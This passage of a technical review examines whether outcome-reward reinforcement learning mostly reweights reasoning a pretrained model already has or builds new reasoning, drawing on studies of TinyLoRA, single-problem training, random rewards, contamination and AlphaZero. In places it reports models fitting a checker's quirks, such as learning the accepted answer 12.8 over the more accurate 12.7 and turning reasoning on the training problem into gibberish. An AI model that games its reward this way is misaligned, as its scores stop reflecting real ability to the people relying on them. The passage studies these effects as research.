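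After this pretraining, the models wrote the chain in about 25% of samples and answered correctly in those. In the rest they guessed and were right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. With greedy decoding, where a model always picks the most likely next token, they skipped the chain and did no better than chance, even after more than ten million training examples.

A long solution always succeeds and a short one succeeds half the time, so each round of selection doubles the odds of a long solution. If long solutions have a share $p$ before a round, they have a share $2p/(1+p)$ after it, so 25% becomes 40% and then 57%. Greedy decoding switches to long solutions once their share passes one third. Half of the short solutions begin with the same token as the long one, so at a share of one third, the long and short continuations from that token are equally likely.

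The experimental results were consistent with this account. When the team switched to GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100% within a few iterations, and the typical response grew from 1 token to 50. When reinforcement learning started too early in pretraining, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming more accurate, presumably because the models could not yet carry out the steps reliably.

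For a simpler, linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with $\log((1-p)/p)$, where $p$ is the share of long examples. The whole procedure stays efficient unless $p$ shrinks exponentially as the input gets longer. Their proof uses a reward that checks the entire chain of thought, so it does not fully cover outcome-only training.

The team also tested Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics. After fine-tuning on data where only 5% of the examples included a worked solution, the model mostly gave short answers. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on worked solutions in every example. Accuracy kept rising, and the final responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the later gains drew on material from pretraining.

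These experiments show that reweighting alone can turn a model that normally answers immediately into one that normally reasons first. But the researchers put correct chains of thought into the base model's training data, so the results cannot show whether outcome rewards would produce such reasoning without those examples.

### What slows selection in practice

Each update in actual training is a small step, whose size depends on the learning rate, rather than a full round of selection. Plyusov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which every possible output has its own adjustable score. An update changes an output's score in proportion to both the learning rate and the output's current probability. The score of a one-in-a-million pattern therefore changes about a thousand times less than that of a one-in-a-thousand pattern, whereas full selection would double the odds of both. If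 a network behaved like this model, the time a pattern needs to become common would grow roughly in proportion to its rarity, rather than to the logarithm of its rarity.

Rounding can also erase very small updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that bfloat16, a low-precision number format, lost some of the weight changes from reinforcement learning. Training in a more precise format kept those changes but gave the same performance, so the rounding probably mattered little in their case.

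Finite groups are a more serious problem for rare patterns. Let $\tau$ be the probability that a rollout both uses the pattern and succeeds, and let $N$ be the number of rollouts in a group. Plyusov and colleagues derive the probability that a group changes the model without containing a successful use of the pattern:

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

The first term is the probability that no rollout in the group is a successful use. The other two terms remove groups where all rollouts succeed or all fail, because those groups produce no update.

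In the example of the one-in-a-thousand pattern, $\tau$ is 0.0006 and the pass rate is about 30%. The probability that a group produces an update but contains no successful use of the pattern is 42% for groups of 2, 99% for groups of 16 (a usual size), 55% for groups of 1,000 and 5% for groups of 5,000. It is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large ones because they usually include a successful use. Even so, each of R1-Zero's training steps had 32 groups of 16, so a pattern this common would succeed about once every three steps.

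An update can make a correct output that wasn't sampled less likely, because raising the probability of the sampled successes lowers the total probability of the other outputs. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct output rose for every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on fewer of the correct outputs.

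They saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. On a fixed set of correct solutions that the base model rarely wrote, the loss rose by 0.19 with groups of 2 rollouts, by 0.68 with groups of 8 and by 0.52 with groups of 32. Their remedy, F-GRPO, gives less weight to groups in which most rollouts succeed. With groups of 8, it reduced the rise in loss to 0.46 and raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts at a mathematics problem from 64.1% to 70.3%.

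A lower learning rate alone brought that chance to 69.2%, so much of the gain in mathematics may come from changing the model less. On tasks outside mathematics, F-GRPO had a clearer advantage, at 63.3% against 57.9% for the lower learning rate.

A limit on tokens can also keep a pattern from earning rewards. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define the relative budget as

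$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a rollout and $T$ is the number that the base model takes to reach its first correct solution. If a problem takes 4,000 tokens on average and the limit is 1,000, the relative budget is 0.25. As it approaches zero, successes become so rare that the number of rollouts needed for an improvement grows without limit. Training is most efficient when the relative budget is around 1. Far above 1, the model already succeeds easily and each round adds less. Long, careful reasoning, which outcome training often makes more common, is also the kind that a tight limit is most likely to cut off.

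Wachi and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO under different token limits. Accuracy was negligible when the relative budget was far below 1, rose sharply near 1, and levelled off beyond about 1.5. The low scores under tight limits probably reflect both answers that were cut off and a failure to learn. In their theory, Wachi and colleagues assume higher rewards for earlier solutions and exclude problems that the base model cannot solve. They describe the ordinary right-or-wrong reward as an open problem.

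### Change that the reward does not direct

Training can shift a model much further than the minimum of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits needed to make it always succeed. Raising a 25% pass rate to 100% takes at least 2 bits, but a shift of 0.01 bits per token over a 10,000-token chain of thought adds up to 100 bits, fifty times as much. The one-bit limit on information about the scoring rule does not prevent this, because the rest of the shift can come from randomness in sampling or from the update rule.

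Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model little more than success requires. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training ends at the always-successful policy nearest to the starting point if the set of policies the model can represent is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition.

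They also trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The model lost more of its earlier abilities when supervised fine-tuning brought it to the same accuracy than it did when trained with the reward. On the science task, the two methods that trained on the model's own rollouts kept it closer to its starting point than the two that used outside text.

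In a toy task with images of digits, the researchers could calculate which distribution, among those that always succeed, was closest to the original model's. Supervised training on that distribution preserved earlier abilities better than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that reinforcement learning had moved the model somewhat further than necessary.

A network may also be unable to represent the nearest successful distribution, in which case training can push it to a more distant one. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model could see only the previous token when choosing the next, so it could not match the last token to the first while varying the middle one freely. After training with a weak KL penalty, it wrote the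 same token three times in 97% of its samples.

If all 27 sequences were equally likely at the start, narrowing the model to the nine correct ones would take 1.6 bits, and narrowing it to only one of those would take 4.8. Both earn the same reward, so without a KL penalty the objective does not favour a model that preserves every correct solution over a model that repeats a single one.

Sampling noise can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has two equally good ways of writing a solution and uses each half the time. Each round, training keeps eight successful rollouts and makes the model match their mix of styles exactly. The split will usually be uneven, and the next round starts from that split. After about ten rounds on average, one style will have disappeared, which moves the model by one bit without improving accuracy. Real training uses more rollouts and smaller steps, so this drift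 is slower, but the reward does not reverse it.

Useless text can also become more common because it happens to appear in outputs that earn reward. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such text to an organ that has lost its function. Its main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and earns a reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants. After training, the model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases. When the experimenter, Andy Arditi, forced it to decide without writing any reasoning, it still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% when the prompt asked only for a decision.

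The essay concludes that the model no longer needed most of its reasoning, and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The numbers support a weaker claim. If the rule approves about half of the applicants, guessing would be right about half the time. Against that baseline, the forced decisions kept only about half to two-thirds of the gain in accuracy, and the written reasoning may still have contributed the rest.

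Other versions of the loan task give better evidence that text can become more common through correlation alone. Training made the model mention the attribute behind the hidden rule more often when the base model's use of it had tended to accompany correct decisions, and less often when it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income. A base model that discusses income will usually treat a high income as a good sign and decide wrongly. Rollouts that focus on something else, such as the applicant's master's degree, succeed more often, so training reinforces discussion of degrees even though they are irrelevant to the rule. A length penalty would probably remove much of this text. The essay's author and a commenter agree on this, but neither reports a test.

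Finally, the update rule can make a model's wrong answers longer even when the reward has no term for length. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.00058 when the rollout is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000058 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Long failures are therefore penalised less per token than short ones.

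## The case that a few bits are enough for a large change

A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per rollout, but some researchers argue that a well-pretrained model needs very few bits to start behaving very differently. They think outcome rewards work much like a short instruction. Adding the 16 characters "Answer in French" to a prompt changes almost every word of the reply, because the model already knows French.

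The relevant measure of the change is its description length, the number of bits needed to rebuild the trained model from the base model. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7.6 billion weights produces a file of about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but a far shorter description might specify a different model that performs almost as well.

### Few bits, all about the task

Ord remarks that success or failure is nearly always relevant to a task, unlike much of the information in pretraining. This also helps defend outcome rewards, because it suggests that outcome training has a high signal-to-noise ratio even though it provides few bits.

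Defenders of the account use it to explain why the training works so quickly. Performance often improves noticeably within ten steps, and a model can go from barely managing a task to doing it with near-perfect accuracy within hundreds or thousands of steps. Ten steps the size of R1-Zero's would supply at most 5,120 bits.

The account also tries to explain why pretraining misses such easy gains. Late in pretraining, updates for other skills interfere with the updates that would improve any one skill, so the weights keep moving without converging further. When developers lower the learning rate at that stage, some of this noise averages out, and the loss drops quickly before levelling off again. Outcome training would have a similar effect on one kind of task because it removes the competing objectives. That would explain why its gains are fast but uneven, with large improvements on rewarded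 tasks and little change or slight losses elsewhere.

The same people expect the method to work only when the trained model is a few bits away from the base model. Rewards alone could not teach a network a language from scratch. Early game-playing agents had to learn perception and action from rewards, and they needed enormous amounts of play. A pretrained model needs only an adjustment. The need to start close to the target also gives developers a reason for "mid-training", which is extra next-token training on material that resembles the target tasks, done before reinforcement learning starts. Patel's point about pass rates therefore still holds, because the base model has to succeed occasionally. The disagreement is about how much rewards can change the model once it does.

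This explanation of pretraining noise is speculative, and it understates the noise in outcome training. The same score multiplies every token in a rollout, useful or not, so it takes many rollouts to get a clear signal.

### How resampling separates signal from noise

Morris and colleagues explain that a few bits can produce a large change because the score labels each rollout, so over many fresh samples the features linked to success add up and the unrelated ones cancel out.

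Suppose half of all rollouts include a check of the arithmetic. Rollouts with the check succeed 55% of the time, and rollouts without it succeed 45% of the time. Each rollout scores +1 if it includes the check and succeeds, or omits the check and fails, and −1 otherwise. The average score is +0.1, with a standard deviation of about 1. After 100 rollouts, the expected total is 10 and the typical error is also about 10, so the effect is hard to see. After 10,000 rollouts, the expected total is 1,000 and the typical error is about 100. A habit unrelated to success would have an expected total of zero and about the same error. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, while the typical error grows only with the square root of that number.

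A worked example in supervised fine-tuning has no such label. Nothing in it marks which features of the solution matter, so the model has to learn the author's phrasing and notation along with the method. Repeating the example does not help, because the irrelevant details are the same every time. Morris and colleagues therefore predicted that supervised training would need much more capacity in the weights than outcome training to reach the same accuracy.

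### Training thirteen numbers

To test this, Morris and colleagues needed an adapter much smaller than a rank-1 LoRA, with its roughly 3 million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W + U \Sigma M V^\top, \qquad \text{with } M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard factorisation of $W$ and represent its strongest directions. The main experiments used two of these directions. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, and many weight matrices can share them, so a single trained number can adjust the whole network.

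The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with an exact-match reward. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and to 95% with 120. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

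Three passes through the data with four rollouts per problem make 90,000 rollouts, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13-parameter adapter could store only 208 bits. Most of the improvement on GSM8K can therefore be described in at most 208 bits, given the base model and the fixed random matrices.

The size of that improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two starting points. Its text uses a baseline of 76%, but its results table lists 88.2% for the untrained 7B model and 76.0% for the 3B model. The table also lists 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder problems, which would be a gain of only 3.6 points over the 88.2% baseline. The paper is also inconsistent about the 95% figure, linking 95% accuracy to 120 parameters in one place and to 10,000 in another. Elsewhere it reports that 120 parameters recover 95% of the improvement.

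The results on a wider set of tests depend less on GSM8K. Here the researchers trained on 8,523 hard problems and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The right-hand column is for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
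| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training just 13 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave it 87%. But nearly two-thirds of the 13-parameter gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the gaps.

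Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the accuracy from full training, which fits the idea that a model that has already learned more needs less new information.

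Morris and colleagues suggest that so few numbers can be enough because the model already has the knowledge and training changes only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) similarly suspect that their larger adapters mainly learned the format of reasoning that the reward favoured. They applied LoRA and reinforcement learning to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and for about $9 their best version reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 23.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is from 7 correct answers to 13, and the base model had already learned from DeepSeek's R1.

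### Compressing a trained update

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the bits in an update explicitly. They wanted to guarantee a trained model's accuracy on new problems from the same source as the training problems. A short update leaves little room for memorising individual answers, so its accuracy on the training problems should mostly carry over. The main term in the possible drop is

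$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the description length in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems. For their mathematics model, $C$ was 7,726 and $m$ was 456,285, so this term comes to 7.7 percentage points. An update 10,000 times longer would give 770 points and guarantee nothing.

Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. They then trained a student, a second copy of the base model with a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 numbers. The student wrote its own rollouts and the teacher scored every token, a method called on-policy distillation. Finally, they rounded each number in the student's adapter to one of five values and compressed the result.

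The finished updates took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987, just under one kilobyte, for writing database queries. On average, the updates were 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers' adapters, and the students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. In all four areas, the method could guarantee, with 95% confidence, an accuracy 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy.

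These description lengths are compatible with the one-bit limit. Each teacher trained for 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 102,400 rollouts. Even under the stricter limit of about 3.2 bits per group of eight rollouts, the rewards for single-answer problems could supply about 40,000 bits, more than five times what the mathematics update needed.

But a short description can be hard to find. A six-digit combination is short, yet guessing it can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. In this experiment, training the rank-64 adapter found the solution, and the small adapter then learned from a teacher that scored every token. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small adapter directly on the task reward, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. The compressed size therefore measures how briefly the result of training can be stated, and is weaker evidence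 of how easily training on an outcome reward can find it.

The students also learned some output formatting. In the database task, a malformed answer earned −1, a wrong query 0 and a correct one +1. The average reward rose from 0.04 for the base model to 0.64 for the student, and some of that rise may come from putting queries inside the required tags. Mathematics training also helped in the other three areas, most of all in general knowledge, where the final answer has to go in a box, as it does in mathematics. This shared format could account for some of the transfer, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to better reasoning.

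### Training on a single problem

Short descriptions suggest that a model might also need very little training data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled 8 rollouts per copy. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0% (74.8% in the comparison below). Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised it to 75.2%.

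The base model could nearly solve the sail problem. It usually reached the last step, the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The dataset gives the answer as 12.8, and 6.3% of the base model's samples gave that answer. Learning which answer the checker accepts therefore provided about $\log_2(1/0.063)$, or 4 bits. After the first success, an observer who knew that the checker accepts a single answer could predict every later score, so the rewards from more than a million rollouts held only about 4 bits of Shannon information about the scoring rule.

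The rest of the improvement must have come from somewhere else. One candidate is an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that encourages varied output. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing or removing the reward:

| Answer that earned the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% | 17.9% |
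| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| 929725, an arbitrary wrong answer | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| None, with the other training terms kept | 65.4% | 7.1% |

On MATH500, training without a reward produced about three-quarters of the full gain. The base model often failed for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In one example, it repeated a stray word from web code and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fixing such format errors, both with one training problem and with the full set, though they find that the sail problem adds more. The AIME results support them, since training without a reward barely helped there, while training with a correct or nearly correct answer more than doubled accuracy.

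The reward also produces most of the gain without the entropy bonus, since the policy gradient alone raised MATH500 accuracy to 71.8%. The bonus matters more later in training. The model solved the training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average score across six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Once the model succeeds this reliably, most groups contain only successes and produce no policy gradient. Without the bonus, there was little improvement after about step 150.

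After about 1,400 steps, the model's reasoning on the sail problem began to turn into long multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, while its reasoning on test problems stayed readable and accurate. The text on the sail problem changed greatly despite there being only four bits of information about the answer, and most of the change was unrelated to the answer.

Other models gained less from a single problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500 after training on one problem, but only to 43.2% after training on the full set of 1,209. The later paper *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works even better. Such broad effects are easier to explain if training brings out general habits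 of answering than if the model learns new methods from one problem.

### Rewards that contain no information

Random rewards are a harder test of the idea because they carry no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

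Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math's answers. One explanation is the clipping in GRPO. A random reward raises each token's probability as often as it lowers it, so the changes should cancel on average, but clipping can limit one direction more than the other and so favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code, and strengthening that habit could improve its answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, or how varied its output is. Another view is that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and that whether a model improves depends on how strong it is.

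Contamination is a simpler explanation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which models had to complete each MATH500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so many of them were probably in Qwen's pretraining data. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* acknowledges possible contamination in the MATH data but describes its own training data as clean.

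*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines why a contaminated model would score poorly before training, and describes the change during training as a switch into a mode that relies on memorised material. The low initial score may also be partly due to how researchers test the untrained model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping for a prompt, sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen base models. This makes the starting score too low, so any training that gets the model used to the template looks like progress in mathematics. Reinforcement learning produced only marginal gains in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which was already used to the format.

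*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to estimate how much ability a model can reach without any feedback about correctness. In one experiment, the prompts contained strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two kinds of prompt led to sharply different outcomes, even though neither contained a real problem. The instruction can draw out useful behaviour, which random updates can happen to reinforce. If random rewards produce the same gain as correct rewards, the gain is no evidence that the checker taught the model anything, so experiments with correct rewards need a random-reward comparison.

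### Which tokens and weights change

If the change has a short description, it might also be visible in a small part of the model's output. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for it by generating text with a base model and its trained version together. The trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.3% of 120 AIME problems per attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model. The combined procedure compared the two models' most likely next tokens at every position. If they matched, it sampled the token from the base model, and if they differed, it used the trained model's most likely token.

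The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Each of these tokens also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. Responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar result by Meng and colleagues, who used a different rule to choose where the trained model supplied tokens.

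Four per cent of a 6,200-token response is still about 250 tokens, and the trained model had to choose each one in context. The experiment therefore shows that the visible differences are sparse, which is weaker than showing that they have a short description. Zhang and colleagues also tried changes that are short to describe:

- Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. The result may be partly luck, since "Alright, I" reached only 11.6% and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs.
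- Sharpening the base model's distribution, so that likely responses become even more likely, takes a single number to describe. It recovered 18–27% of the gain on MATH500 for three pairs of models and gave no consistent gain on AIME.
- Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions cut accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model uses that word often.

In a sample of successful responses, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words, and only a small share were pause words. The improvement seems to come from choosing the right word for each situation, which a fixed rule about words cannot do. A small change to the weights can do this because it acts on the network's existing representation of each situation, which may be why training a few hundred parameters can achieve more than a list of favoured words.

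Some experiments adjust these internal representations directly. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations as it generates text, to encourage a certain behaviour. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) builds a hybrid in which the base model writes every token, while signals from a reasoning model determine when to add vectors for behaviours such as backtracking. The paper concludes that reasoning models mainly learn when to use mechanisms that the base model already has. However, the researchers trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's tokens at positions where the two models disagreed, so the vectors could carry some of what the reasoning model had learned.

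*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector derived from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model already represented something related to backtracking, and further training connected it to the behaviour. Such a connection could be new and still take only a few bits to describe.

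Changes in the weights are harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across ten language models and seven training algorithms, reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of the parameters and left the rest effectively unchanged. Some of this sparsity may be due to rounding, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that low-precision formats erase small weight changes. Even 5% of a seven-billion-parameter model is 350 million parameters. The updates also had nearly full rank, so a low-rank adapter could not reproduce them exactly. Low-rank adapters nevertheless reach similar accuracy, which means many different updates lead to about the same performance. Ordinary training does not have to find the update with the shortest description, so the sparsity of its updates is weak evidence of how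 short that description could be.

### How far this reaches

Most of this evidence comes from school and contest mathematics, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge about their own results, and from models that were already close to success. Small changes achieved less when the base model was further from success. In the single-problem experiments, the model almost never earned a reward on two of the training problems, because one had a wrong label and the other was too hard. Training on them brought MATH500 accuracy to 54% and 45%, below the 65% the same model reached without any reward. In the TinyLoRA experiments, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the gain from full training for the instruction-tuned model but only 29% for the mathematics model. The mathematics model had more to gain from full training and may also have had more to learn about the expected answer format.

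A change with a short description may still be more than reweighting. A model that would answer an English question in French once in a million attempts can do so every time after a 16-character instruction. Similarly, a few hundred bits in the weights might produce reasoning that the base model would almost never write. But a short description does not remove the obstacle in Patel's argument, that a pattern has to appear before a reward can strengthen it.

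The runs that measured description length were also short. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K experiments used 90,000 rollouts each, and the teachers that Zhu and colleagues compressed were trained on about 102,000, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. If longer training only makes existing habits more reliable, the number of bits needed for an adequate update should stop growing early in a run, whereas it should keep growing if training keeps adding new methods. These experiments measured only the end of each run, so they cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

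## The case that long training runs add up to new reasoning

People who expect long runs to produce new reasoning point out that training stops sampling from the base model after the first update. Each update changes the model that writes the next batch. A pattern that the base model writes once in a trillion rollouts, too rarely to find with any realistic number of samples from that model, can therefore become common enough during training to earn rewards, and the model can then combine it with others. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models the company trained with very large reinforcement learning runs, presents this kind of sustained exploration and feedback as a route to self-improving models.

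### How small changes could build on each other

Suppose a method of solving problems combines four habits: restating the problem, trying small cases, guessing a general rule, and testing the rule on a new case. If each habit appears independently in one rollout per thousand, all four appear together in one per trillion. But if each habit by itself doubles the success rate on some of the training problems, about ten full rounds of selection could bring each one into half of all rollouts. All four would then appear together in one rollout in 16, and no step would have required sampling anything rarer than one in a thousand.

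The accumulation argument depends on whether partial progress earns a reward. A lock with four dials of 1,000 positions each has a trillion combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct number, a thief needs at most 4,000 tries. An outcome reward gives no such feedback if three of the habits are useless without the fourth. If those three waste tokens or cause mistakes, training will make them rarer.

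A habit may also spread from problems where it earns rewards to problems where it never has. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified model that first picks a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. After training on problems $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its probability of picking $z$ on a different problem $x'$ is

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

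where $c(x', x_i)$ measures how far the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap. Suppose there are only two strategies, and training multiplies the odds of the better one by 1,000 on each of three easy problems. If each easy problem has an overlap of 0.5 with a hard one, the odds on the hard problem rise by a factor of $1{,}000^{1.5}$, or about 32,000. A strategy that the model would have tried there once in a million attempts now appears in about 3% of them, although no rollout on the hard problem has earned a reward.

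The formula assumes that the representations stay fixed and that the training problems do not overlap. It also implies that if the easy problems favour a strategy that fails on the hard one, training suppresses the strategy that would have worked. The list of strategies is fixed, so the formula describes a reweighting of existing strategies, though reweighting on this scale could look like a new ability.

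Cheng and colleagues looked for such shifts by training Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then compared 16 responses from the trained model with 16 from the base model on each of 240 questions. In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's responses to the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared pairs of positions directly all 16 times, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 responses. Some of these strategies may have been uncommon rather than absent before training, since a strategy used 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. The average number of different strategies per question also fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. This loss makes accumulation harder, because a model that keeps fewer strategies has fewer to combine.

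The argument also implies that the number of updates matters separately from the number of rollouts. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) writes the total number of rollouts as the product of problems per step, rollouts per problem, and update steps. Only additional steps let the model build on what it has already learned. A single update with 5.3 million rollouts would have R1-Zero's whole bit budget, but every rollout would come from the base model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), training with 5 rollouts per problem reached about the same peak performance as training with 64 and needed less computation early on. This fits the idea that sampling very many rollouts per problem adds little, although the experiment did not test for new reasoning patterns.

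### Keeping the pass rate near one half

Long training runs need a continuing supply of suitable problems to keep building up new reasoning. As a model masters a fixed set, more groups contain only successes, and those groups produce no updates. With 16 rollouts per problem, this happens in about 19% of groups at a pass rate of 90%, and in 85% at 99%. A curriculum replaces the mastered problems with harder ones, which brings the pass rate back towards one half. It can also reward partial progress by introducing problems that need two of the four habits before problems that need all four.

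Even a crude curriculum seems to help. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Permanently removing every problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts raised the projected pass rate for a very long run. Dropping a problem's group of attempts from the batch when they all received the same score also raised it. Xiaomi's training likewise filters out groups in which all attempts pass or all fail.

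Choosing the problems also adds information beyond the one-bit limit, which covers only the scores. Developers who order problems so that each builds on the last pass on some of their own knowledge of the subject, even if every score is only right or wrong.

Self-play keeps the pass rate near one half automatically, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. Mathematics problems have no opponent, so a person or another program has to keep writing harder ones whose answers a checker can verify.

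### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero show

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the usual evidence that self-play can produce new strategies. The original AlphaGo imitated moves from human games, then played against itself and learned by policy gradient from wins and losses alone. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play, with the rules but no human games, and became stronger than any human at Go and chess. A system can evidently accumulate strategies that it would almost never have produced at the start.

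But AlphaZero learned from much more than one score per game. Before each move, it ran a tree search, which explored hundreds of possible continuations and spent more time on the moves that looked promising. The share of the search that went to each move then became a target for the network, with the loss

$$\ell = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a) \log p_\theta(a)$$

where $\pi_{\text{search}}(a)$ is the search's probability for move $a$ and $p_\theta(a)$ is the network's. This is the pretraining loss with a search result in place of the next word. A game of 200 moves supplied 200 such targets, as well as a final result that trained the network to predict the winner. The search turned computation into detailed corrections, which the network could not have produced in a single pass. AlphaZero's success therefore shows that long training can add up to new strategies, but it does not show that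 one score per attempt is enough.

AlphaGo's move 37, Patel's example of a discovered strategy, does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards either, because AlphaGo also searched during its matches. Games have exact rules, so a program can simulate what follows from any move with little computation, whereas a half-finished proof is much harder to evaluate. *DeepSearch* (2025) nevertheless adds tree search to the training of language models. It reports that this makes learning more efficient than adding training steps alone, which brought only marginal gains as computation grew exponentially. This is modest evidence because the comparison favours the paper's own method, but it suggests that AlphaZero's search contributed something that longer training does not easily replace.

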